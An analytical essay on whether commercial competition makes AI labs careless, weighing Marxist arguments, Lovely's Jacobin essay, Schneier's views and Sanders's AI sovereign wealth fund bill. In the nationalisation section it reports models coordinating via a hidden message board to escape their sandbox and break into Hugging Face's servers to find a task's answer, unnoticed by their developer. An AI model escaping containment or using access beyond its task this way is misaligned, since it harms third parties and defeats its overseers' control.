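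Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence, which comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money moving between organisations, and histories of eugenics, from which they think these movements partly descend. They name current and former billionaires, including Musk, Altman, Andreessen and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who together have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs.

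This is decent evidence about where the goal of AGI came from and who first paid for it. It is much weaker evidence about why a lab would drop a week of testing in 2026, when most of the money comes from ordinary investors. Torres's summary contains two instructions, to build quickly and to keep control. Corner-cutting happens when they conflict, and the ideology doesn't specify which should take priority. Moskovitz has funded research on AI risk for years, while Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology. A theory that puts both men in one movement can't easily predict how fast either would go.

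Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design a proper set of tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it is for. If they are right, a lab with the same goal would still build something unsafe even if it took more time or had a different owner.

### Sincere beliefs that pay

A founder who says that AI will save millions of lives may be sincere, advertising, or convinced of it because the belief is convenient. We can't tell which from interviews, partly because such statements are useful to the company. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of its responsible practices. If so, a reputation for caring about safety helps the company hire, and even a cynical founder would cultivate it. Hao guesses that Altman never had much conviction about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit and valued the structure for the goodwill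 and recruits it brought.

Financial interests can shape even the definition of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly treated AGI as reached when AI could generate $100 billion in profits. The agreement shows how a company can turn a belief about the future of humanity into a financial target. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff thought of AGI that way, since a contract needs a measurable trigger.

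Beliefs can also be sincere and still owe their influence to investors. Suppose twenty people want to start a lab, ten of whom think speed is vital and ten of whom want to go slowly. Investors fund five, all from the first group, because they promise faster growth. Every funded founder can truthfully say that money isn't the reason for the hurry. But investors who chose founders from the second group would have produced slower labs without changing anyone's mind.

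Early investors didn't always choose that way. Anthropic's first backers included Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. So people who feared a careless race helped start one of its leading competitors, which fits the prestige-and-belief view well. But donors of that kind couldn't have supplied what Anthropic later raised on the stock market. As the sums grow, ordinary investors have more say over which believers can continue.

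### What founders' behaviour could reveal

A lab's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements when those actions require a sacrifice and the possible motives would lead to different choices. Its choices would be especially informative if an equally careful rival took the lead, or if the lab were far ahead of everyone.

| Main motive | An equally careful rival takes the lead | The lab is far ahead |
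|---|---|---|
| Being first | Hurries to catch up | Can afford to slow down |
| Bringing benefits sooner | Has less reason to hurry, since patients gain either way | Keeps hurrying, because delay costs lives |
| "Better us than them" | Relaxes, or helps the rival | Slows down and uses the lead for testing |
| Power or personal rivalry | Hurries to catch up | Slows down if the lead looks safe |
| Profit | Hurries if customers are leaving | Weighs each week's lost sales against the risk |

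Founders have mixed motives, and few will admit that a rival is as careful as they are. Still, if a founder says "better us than them" but never slows down, even when a rival is very careful or the founder's company has a long lead, outsiders have good reason to doubt that explanation.

Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab that cared only about being first would be unlikely to delay training voluntarily.

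The delay fits sincere concern about safety, but the commercial-pressure view also predicts it, because Anthropic had more money than ever when it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A similar delay while the company was short of cash and losing customers would be much stronger evidence of what its leaders believe.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. The two disagree about how hard the safety problem is, and Amodei's promise depends on his own judgment of that difficulty. Outsiders could hold him to the promise only if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change his mind.

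## The socialist argument for non-commercial control

Socialists would say that whether Amodei keeps his promise to stop depends less on his judgment or honesty than on his competitors, who would take his customers and investors if he did. People who accept this argument will expect little from better founders and will want to change the conditions they compete under.

Socialists who write about AI agree much more on this point than on what should replace the companies. The argument that only non-commercial control can make AI safe because competition makes labs careless also needs several extra premises, and some of the best-known texts don't supply them.

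### Competition and the good capitalist

The point about character comes from Marx's discussion of working hours in English factories in *Capital Volume One*. He quotes E. F. Sanderson, of a steel firm, on why it would be hard to stop employing boys under 18 at night. Sanderson argued that men would cost more, but probably not enough more to let manufacturers raise the price of steel, so the firms would have to bear the extra cost themselves.

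Marx is contemptuous of Sanderson, but he writes that the treatment of workers doesn't depend on the "good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because competition acts on every owner through "external coercive laws". A kind owner who sent the boys home at night would have higher costs than competing mills, and could keep doing so only until his money ran out.

Suppose five labs sell similar models, and one of them puts a fifth of its computing power into safety work that customers never see. On the same budget, it has to train smaller models or train them later. Its sales grow more slowly, so it raises less money for the next model and falls further behind. Eventually its founders either cut the safety work or lose their influence on the industry. Either way, the leading labs are those that spend little on safety, even though nobody intended this.

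The usual safeguards inside a company have the same weakness. A public-benefit charter lets directors put safety ahead of sales, but it doesn't replace the lost sales. An ethics board can advise managers to wait, but managers under commercial pressure will stop consulting it. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included Google co-founder Larry Page, met in 2015 and never again.

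Competition should constrain AI labs less than it constrained steel firms. Steel from one mill is much like steel from another, while only a handful of labs sell frontier models. Some of their founders also have years of funding and can outvote their shareholders, which gives them some room to be good. Marx's argument is therefore stronger for expensive precautions that go on for years than for an extra week of testing. A rich lab could afford a delay like Anthropic's six weeks even if Marx was right.

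### From competition to public control

To conclude that only non-commercial control can make AI safe, a socialist needs four premises:

1. Competition punishes a lab that spends much more on safety than its rivals do.
2. Some of the safety work that advanced AI needs will cost a lab more than the lab gets back.
3. No law that leaves the labs in the hands of profit-seeking owners can make up the difference.
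4. Some non-commercial owner could put safety first and keep doing so.

Many pro-market economists would accept that competition penalizes costly safety work and that some of it never pays for itself. They would conclude that the law should require every lab to do it. Marx's own chapter complicates the socialist argument here, because it describes laws that changed what private owners did.

The change took decades. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but provided no money to enforce them, and they had no effect. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children between 9 and 13 to eight hours a day. Mill owners responded by moving children in and out of work at irregular times, so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. An 1844 Act made owners set factory hours by a public clock, such as the nearest railway clock. From May 1848, the law limited women and young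 people to ten hours a day.

Some mill owners who had obeyed the 1833 Act petitioned Parliament about unfair competition from those who broke it. This fits Marx's theory well, because an owner who would like to behave decently can do so when everyone else has to. Marx wrote that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and his example of that compulsion is a law that let the owners keep their mills.

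A socialist can reply that AI companies are too powerful for such laws to work, or that society won't have 46 years to get them right. Lovely reports that Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, then said in November that current models didn't need heavy regulation. Microsoft lobbied to exclude models like ChatGPT from the European Union's AI Act, but failed. Its lobbying is evidence that companies try to weaken the law, but not that they always succeed.

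A better reason to doubt the comparison is that factory inspectors could check working hours with a clock, while nobody has an equally simple way to measure whether a model is safe. Labs could therefore evade a safety law more easily than mill owners could evade a limit on hours. But a ministry that took over a lab would lack such a measure too. It would see more of the lab's records, but it would also have its own reasons for wanting the project to succeed.

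The premise that some non-commercial owner could do better also needs an argument. Without one, someone who accepted the rest of the argument should conclude that nobody ought to build advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone, holds roughly that view. He told Lovely he wants a treaty that bans everyone, including governments and their armed forces, from building superintelligence.

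The conclusion can take three forms. Non-commercial control is *necessary* if no for-profit lab could be safe, however strict the law. It is *sufficient* if it would make AI safe without any other measures. It is *helpful* if it would reduce the danger at all. One for-profit lab that stayed safe at the frontier for many years would refute the claim of necessity, and one reckless public lab would refute the claim of sufficiency. The claim that it helps is harder to refute, because that requires comparing many labs of both kinds.

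### Lovely's essay and the Soviet objection

Garrison Lovely's essay was the cover story of the winter 2024 issue of *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, which was devoted to AI. He complains that the left has mostly ignored the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and he tries to show that profit makes extinction more likely.

Lovely's clearest statement of Marx's point comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who said that given such intense competition he didn't think "that intentions particularly matter". Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, so he presumably thought that what people do inside a lab matters somewhat. An unnamed developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the labs' leaders believe AI will make money unnecessary and seek profit mainly to raise funds, but that the investors who provide the funds then push for profit in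 earnest.

Lovely's main example of a failed charter is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. Within days, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and most of them signed a letter threatening to accept. The dismissal also disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

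This is good evidence that investors and staff with shares can overpower a charity's board. It doesn't show whether they would have overruled a decision to stop an unsafe launch, because Lovely also reports that the board acted mainly out of mistrust of Altman rather than immediate worry about safety.

Lovely ends by describing the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity", but his argument is more modest. He titles one section "Capitalism Makes It Worse" and writes that companies will press on for riches "or simply the glory of creating digital superintelligence". The desire for glory could also drive a state laboratory. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who finds it weird that AI isn't a government project, but doesn't call for public ownership himself. The remedies he discusses are mostly regulation, international agreements and a slower pace.

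In his book *Obsolete* (2026), Lovely focuses more on work. He argues that AI companies are trying to build a machine that produces labor itself, which would use huge amounts of capital to put other people out of work for the benefit of shareholders. The publisher promises a plan for deciding AI's future "democratically", which could mean public ownership or strict laws on private companies.

When Lovely shared the *Jacobin* essay online, a commenter replied that the pressure to build dangerous technology isn't unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, spent a larger share of its economy on research in 1980 than the United States did, and was no more careful. In China, the commenter added, state priorities drive much of the AI industry. The philosopher David Chalmers had told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure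 to build AGI.

Lovely answered that he had meant to describe the world as it is, without saying much about what would happen under a very different system. But he found it interesting that all the leading labs were companies. A company that replaces workers with AI can become much more profitable. A government that does the same may gain economic growth and military strength, but it has to worry about unrest and losing public support. He also thought governments were more likely to pay to prevent harm that a company would leave others to bear.

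Another commenter suggested that capitalism speeds AI up because the owner of a data center keeps the income from it, while an official who spent a fifth of the national economy on computers might gain no more than any other citizen. The first commenter agreed, but thought the difference was too small to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about extinction.

Lovely's reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that non-commercial control would help, but it gives up the claim that such control is necessary. The reply is most convincing for governments that worry about jobs and votes, and much less so for a government that thinks AI will decide its next war, which may put up with a lot of unrest to avoid losing. The commenter's Soviet examples come largely from weapons programs, where the fear of losing a war was strongest.

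### A case for nationalising the labs

An essay of August 2026, written to persuade left-wing organisers, goes further than Lovely and calls for the government to take control of the labs. It starts from a break-in by OpenAI's models. During development, the models set up a message board in the company's code to share ways of escaping the closed environment they were working in. They got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, to look for the answer to a cybersecurity task. According to the essay, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face contacted it.

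The author blames negligence, which the author attributes to the market. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work, though tools for doing so existed. No company seemed likely to face legal consequences for its models' break-ins. The author concludes that misaligned systems, which pursue unintended goals, are probably a product of free-market competition rather than of the technology itself.

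That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The essay describes some of the available monitoring as low-cost, and competition gives a company little reason to skip a cheap precaution that could prevent a public embarrassment. Hurry or carelessness might explain the lapse, but both can also occur at a public lab. The author has a better case about how a company responds after the lapse. Once a model has learned to break into other companies' systems, the safest response may be to return to an earlier version and retrain it. That is expensive, and a company competing for customers has a strong reason to avoid it.

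The author suggests two forms of nationalisation. In the milder form, government officials would work inside the labs and could stop anything they thought dangerous, much as the government supervises weapons makers. In the stronger form, only a publicly owned lab could develop frontier AI. The milder form would leave the shareholders in place, so it is closer to strict regulation than to non-commercial control. If it worked, a lab run for profit could be safe, and the author says only that full public ownership may be necessary.

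Public ownership can also bring the profit motive back. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan to take half of the leading AI companies' shares for a public fund, and the author worries that a government that paid for social programs out of AI profits would find it harder to slow AI down. The author therefore wants any public lab to have a carefully written mandate, so that it doesn't become a monopoly run to pay a dividend.

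Technical failure is a separate problem, as the author admits. Misalignment could come from a political failure to control the race or from a more ordinary engineering failure, and a misaligned system would still be quite bad under democratic governance. Lovely's essay includes a 2023 warning from a group of prominent researchers that nobody knew how to make AI reliably follow complex values. A new owner wouldn't know either, but might give researchers more time to find out. This would be valuable only if more time would help solve the problem and the new owner really does wait.

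### Capitalism as a misaligned optimiser

Some writers on the left think the fear of runaway AI is a description of capitalism. An optimiser is anything that pushes hard towards a particular target, and it is misaligned if that target leaves out things people care about. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A corporation that will do anything for profit looks rather similar.

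In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology billionaires expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that is how they behave, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar case that December in his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* According to Boing Boing's summary (2017), he thinks of corporations as "slow AIs", machines that people built to pursue growth above any moral consideration.

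The comparison explains how an organisation can do harm that none of its members wants. Scott Alexander accepts that part in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He writes that everyone at Facebook knows people value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on it. An AI could likewise understand human values well and still not pursue them.

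Alexander thinks Chiang then draws the wrong conclusion. If corporations already behave like misaligned AI, that doesn't mean misaligned AI is impossible, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't prove that nobody will ever build one. Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing mainly about the dangers of capitalism. Lovely takes the comparison the way Alexander would like, writing that he isn't reassured when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence.

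Chiang offers little support to those who want public ownership as a way to control superintelligence, because he doubts that superintelligence is coming. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, becomes less plausible the more closely people examine it.

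The comparison also applies to governments. Alexander lists politics among the optimisers because it optimises relentlessly for getting elected. A ministry in charge of AI would have its own target, such as a successful launch before an election, which could leave out safety just as profit does. Control by voters might still be better than control by shareholders, but that needs a separate argument.

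Profit could also affect the goals developers train AI to pursue, which adds to the case against commercial control. Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Lovely that anyone who worries about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run largely by AI systems that companies have trained to maximise profit. Even a careful company with plenty of time could build such a system. A public owner could choose a different goal, but would face the same technical problem of getting the system to adopt it.

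### Where Schneier draws the line

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, tries to separate the things people dislike about AI that would go away under different owners from those that wouldn't.

Schneier distinguishes AI's technological problems from questions about capitalism. The technological problems include AI's tendency to miss context, mix up facts and fall for simple tricks. The questions about capitalism include who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy, how much it damages the environment and whether companies take publishers' work without paying. His example is an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The technology is the same in both cases, and market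 incentives determine which happens.

Some problems fall into both categories. Schneier counts flattery and false confidence as technological problems, but he says companies choose to train models this way because it pleases users. He also thinks the big developers have become better at keeping models within their guardrails because they made it a priority. The August essay on nationalisation, however, describes the same companies' models breaking into other people's computers. Both accounts could be right if companies work hardest on the faults their customers notice, which don't include break-ins at other companies.

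Schneier's remedies would mostly leave AI companies in private hands. He wants them to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, and he wants higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and a legal duty to people other than majority shareholders. He opposes pausing AI research or slowing AI down, so his objection to capitalism isn't that it makes labs hurry. He admires Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computers with properly licensed data. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a useful model, but its developers weren't competing to lead the field, so it doesn't show whether they would have stayed careful in a race.

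His blog also carries a case for public ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially, whether or not they have been unsafe.

### Who says that it is necessary

Marxist theorists make the boldest claim. The publisher's summary of *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, describes AI as capital's ultimate weapon, which will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into enhanced beings who work for wages until the end of the universe, "a fate that is only avoidable by communist revolution". Khreiche writes in *Book Review* that the three theorists take AGI seriously and end the book by asking whether revolutionaries could take over capitalist machinery for their own purposes.

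This claim of necessity concerns obsolescence and wage labor rather than accidents or testing. It also requires a revolution, which would involve much more than putting a few labs under state ownership in an otherwise capitalist economy.

In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 4*, Exley also argues that public ownership is the only arrangement that can work, but for a different reason. If AI replaces most paid work, he argues, people will have no wages to spend and companies will have no customers. He thinks taxing private owners to support everyone else can't fix this, so the public must own the machines. He admits the result could be deeply unfair, with a small group of political insiders in control.

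| Work | Claim about control | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Lovely, 2024 essay | Less commercial pressure would help | Human extinction |
| August 2026 essay on nationalisation | Some government control is needed; full public ownership may be | Misaligned systems and break-ins |
| Dyer-Witheford and Kjøsen | Communist revolution is necessary | Human obsolescence |
| Exley | Public ownership is necessary | Economic collapse |
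| Schneier | Reform of private companies; public models would help | Concentrated power and unfair costs |

No work in the table claims that public ownership would be enough to make AI safe, and some socialists oppose it entirely, as Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) shows. The works that say outright that public or communist control is necessary are mainly about jobs and power, while those that deal most directly with dangerous AI make weaker claims about ownership.

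Someone can want public ownership and also want AI to develop quickly. Exley expects the big AI companies to go bankrupt and the public to take over their models and data centers. He hopes the public will then "keep our foot on the gas of growth and innovation", partly to cure cancer.

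## Disputes on the left over who should own AI

Exley hopes a public owner would keep AI growing quickly, while some others on the left fear it would. In June 2026 they gained a specific plan to argue about, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public take half the shares of the country's biggest AI companies. Nearly everyone on the left who responded wants to weaken the labs' current owners, but they disagree about whether a new owner would rush less.

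### What the Sanders bill would do

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders said his plan aimed to give the public a say in how companies develop AI and a share of the wealth. He introduced the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

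Companies would pay the one-time tax in new shares. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to a public fund, cutting an investor's 10% stake to 5%. Neither the government nor the company would spend any cash. But whenever the company later sold a share to an investor, it would have to give the fund another one free, so raising money would cost the existing owners more.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from large AI models, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robots, so a lab with no sales would owe nothing, however fast it was working. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the value of the shares at $7 trillion. The labs would probably supply the smaller part. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, estimates that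 Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business would contribute over $1 trillion. Much of the rest would presumably come from chipmakers such as Nvidia.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each company's board, but under the bill the commission would have to win as many seats as its shares entitle it to, and that number would depend on each company's voting rules.

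The fund would receive half of every class of share, including the special shares that give founders extra votes. Taken literally, the bill would cut the Anthropic founders' share of the vote from 50.1% to about 25%. That may be the bill's most important effect for anyone who thinks founders' ambitions drive the race.

### The safety clauses and the money clauses

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it wouldn't have to maximize returns. Its directors could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Directors under a public-benefit charter have to balance the public's interest against the shareholders', whereas these directors would have to advance the five goals without striking that balance.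 A director who thought a model needed another month of testing could vote for the delay without worrying about a shareholder lawsuit. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals or require any particular test.

Other clauses would make it harder to slow the race. One would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Such rules normally protect customers from price-fixing, but a court might well apply this one to a joint slowdown. The main advantage of owning half of every lab is that the owner could make them all wait at once, so that none lost customers to the others. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down and that his bill would allow it. As written, the bill would more clearly allow the commission to slow one lab at a time, and each lab already fears having to slow down alone.

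Google and Meta would also have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest of their operations. The new AI companies would lose the advertising income that now pays for their research, and would face pressure to earn revenue, which they have mostly avoided so far. The same part of the bill would forbid AI companies to share directors with other organisations, so most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would apparently have to leave either the foundation's board or the company's.

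Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its average market value for direct payments to the public and for services such as health care, education and housing. On $7 trillion, that comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, expect the shares to bring in only tens of billions a year in dividends, but they support public stakes anyway because they care more about the votes than the money. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so it is unclear where the remaining $300 billion or so would come from. Congress might press the companies to make more profit and distribute it.

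Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a version of the Sanders plan with more public control. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) would have the public appoint or elect a majority of each frontier lab's board. A separate agency, modelled on the one that approves medicines, would test models before release, and AI that helps build other AI would face the same safety review as the models it produces. The plan keeps the annual dividend. It is more likely than the Sanders bill to make labs careful, mainly because the agency would test models whether or not their owner wanted it to.

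### Would a different owner slow down?

Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella praise the Sanders plan and want to nationalise the AI companies. Guastella argues in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* that the public built AI, because companies trained it on everyone's work, and should therefore own it. If taxpayers have to rescue the industry, he wants them to get the companies in return. Burgis, in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, thinks executives who predict that their products will destroy huge numbers of jobs can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. Workers' Voice (2026), a socialist group, objects that Sanders would let the current owners keep half. These arguments are about who deserves the proceeds, and they would apply even if nobody were rushing to develop AI.

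Bruenig's argument bears more directly on haste. He says an owner can direct a company in more detail than a regulator can, and can respond to events as they happen instead of waiting years for a new law or rule. During his first term, Donald Trump stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from outsourcing some computing jobs. More recently, he used the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. Bruenig thinks this kind of control is especially useful in an industry that changes quickly and carries serious risks. For example, a public director who learned that a model had broken out of its test environment could ask the board the next day to stop its launch.

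His examples support quick action more than they support owning half the shares. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions and needn't carry any claim on profits. Bruenig also points out that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any of the company, so a determined government can apparently already act fast. But it may not know when to act, and a board seat would help with that.

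In ScienceMon's forum discussion *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* (2026), a commenter called MichaelDickens suggested that private owners might also hurry less if they had less to gain. But a tax that halved every owner's stake may not change whether they want to launch early. Suppose an early launch would add $1 billion to a company's value, even after allowing for the cost of a possible accident. An investor with a 10% stake would gain $100 million. With 5%, she would still gain $50 million, so she would still favor launching early. She would change her mind only if an early launch also damaged something that the tax didn't halve, such as her reputation.

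Cecilia Rikap thinks that owning AI companies isn't the same as controlling them. According to Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, she calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap" because people all over the world supplied the data, and she wants international public institutions instead. Her argument is about fairness, but an international owner could also slow labs in several countries together. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, an August 2026 essay in favour of nationalisation, treats national control as a step towards such a slowdown. It argues that the United States can't credibly negotiate one with China until its government can monitor and control its own labs.

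The *Democratize It* article takes Rikap's side. Its author wouldn't leave decisions about AI to executives, engineers, shareholders or elected officials, and would start with the people AI affects most, especially workers whose jobs it may replace. Those workers would probably introduce AI more slowly than shareholders would. But protecting jobs is different from testing for danger, because a model that threatened nobody's job could still help someone make a biological weapon.

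Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts, which hold property to advance a stated aim instead of enriching particular people. Several trusts with different aims could own AI companies, so control of the technology wouldn't depend on who won the last election. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but these trusts would also own the companies. Profit would become a way to pay for the work. Competition could continue, however, because the trustees of a cancer trust and a clean energy trust might each want the best model first and feel that their cause was too urgent to wait.

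A July 2026 Jacobin article opposes any nationalisation of AI. It describes AI as a weapon that employers use against labour, paying to have computers "know things" so that they can pay less to people who know them. On this argument, a public owner would take over a technology whose purpose is to cut wages, and the shares in a public fund would gain value as companies replaced more workers. This is a good objection to calling the fund a victory for labour, but it is weaker as an argument about safety, because the danger from such a technology also depends on how carefully its owner tests it.

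### What happens when the public needs the dividend

The objection most relevant to racing is that a government that depends on income from AI shares will want AI companies to grow. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, warn that such a government would have reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suited the task. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's Nvidia stake would double too, so they expect its managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policy than they would lose in stock.

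The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication, reaches a similar conclusion from much further left. Before the bill's text appeared, it predicted that the state would gain "an overriding fiscal interest in propping up these valuations", and called the plan a framework for a future bailout. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money, and with $7 trillion at stake, it would have a reason to.

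The August essay applies the objection to safety. Its author agrees with Sanders about the danger and quotes a letter in which Sanders told Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development. But the author fears that relying on AI to pay for social programs would make a pause harder to order. The author wants to redistribute some of the profits, perhaps by other means, but only after the government has control of the technology.

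An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose AI companies are worth $8 trillion and a public fund holds half their shares. Each year the fund pays out 5% of its $4 trillion, or $200 billion, and Congress spends all of it on health insurance and child care. A safety agency then proposes that every lab stop training new models for six months. Share prices fall by 30% when the pause begins and recover when it ends.

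The bill's formula bases the payout on the average of the fund's month-end values over the year. If the fund is worth $2.8 trillion for six months and $4 trillion for the other six, the average is $3.4 trillion, so the payout drops to $170 billion and Congress has to find $30 billion. If share prices never recover, the gap grows to $60 billion a year. The public loses this income because investors now expect less growth, even though the companies may have kept every customer.

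The pause might still be a bargain. If it reduced the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 1 percentage point, it would save the country $100 billion on average. But everyone would see the gap in the budget without seeing the accident that had been avoided.

The example also shows why public ownership could work in the other direction. A private shareholder who approves a risky launch leaves most of any damage to other people, while a government has to deal with harm to its own citizens. Its stake in the outcome therefore makes it a more careful owner than a private investor, but also a less careful regulator once it owns shares. Whether the fund would make AI safer on balance depends on whether the government acts more as an owner or as a regulator. It now has almost no say as an owner but a good deal of power as a regulator, so owning shares could weaken the oversight it already provides.

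Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership contradict each other. Some say a government that owns a company will chase profit and regulate too little, and others say it will ignore profit and interfere too much. He thinks the result depends on the goals of the officials in charge. Equinor, Norway's state-controlled energy company, makes large profits, while the U.S. Postal Service and Samhall in Sweden break even or lose money because they serve other purposes.

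This is a good reply to the claim that a state owner must always put money first, but it is less convincing about the Sanders fund, because nobody's health insurance depends on the share price of the Postal Service. The bill would require officials to protect public safety, but it would also pay voters a dividend that shrinks when AI shares fall, and voters choose the politicians who appoint the officials. To protect commissioners, the bill would let the president dismiss them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. According to the August essay, however, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president full control over firing the heads of independent agencies. A president worried about the dividend might therefore be able to replace commissioners who voted for a pause.

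Evidence from oil funds is mixed. Nathan Sanders and Schneier say dependence on oil companies has held back Norway's climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker reply that Norway has told its fund to push the companies it owns towards net-zero emissions by 2050, although the money came from oil. Neither case is a close match, because Norway moved its oil money into other investments, while the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies. Norway's fund also invests entirely abroad and now limits annual spending to 3% of its value, as the World Socialist Web Site notes in an attack on the fund. The Sanders fund would pay out 5%.

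Alaska is a better warning. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's oil fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend, now also helps pay for the state budget. Alaskans have coped with very uneven payments, though. Their dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later, according to the findings in the Sanders bill. People may accept a bad year more readily than the critics fear, at least if the money is a bonus and doesn't fund their health insurance.

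Nathan Sanders and Schneier would avoid the problem by taxing AI, for example through the electricity that data centers use, and by building public models that private companies have to match. But governments can come to depend on tax revenue too. The real advantage of their tax is that its revenue depends on how much people use AI today. During the six-month pause, people would keep using existing models, so the tax would raise nearly as much as before, while the value of a share would fall as soon as investors expected slower growth.

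Another commenter in the forum discussion, Matrice Jacobine, thinks the objection is very weak because the economy already depends on AI companies doing well. That is true, and pension savers would lose money in a pause whoever owned the other half of the shares. But with a dividend, a pause would also directly cost the government money, which would make the existing problem worse.

### Which designs remove the profit motive

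A design for an AI lab removes the profit motive only if nobody who controls or funds the lab expects a financial return. Most proposals from the left don't meet that condition.

| Design | Who would still want a return | Would the labs still compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax plus public models | Private owners | Yes |
| Sanders fund | Private owners, and a government that spends the payout | Yes |
| El-Sayed's plan | The same, though public directors would have a majority | Yes |
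| Purpose trusts | Possibly nobody | Yes, if there are several |
| National laboratories | Nobody, if Congress pays and expects no surplus | Much less, within one country |

The Sanders fund would mainly change who receives the profit. Unlike passive investors, its directors could vote against profit, but the people they answer to would have a reason to want it. A stake without votes would be worse still. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax on shares, write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the voluntary arrangement Trump and Altman have discussed would probably give the public some of the gains but no say in decisions.

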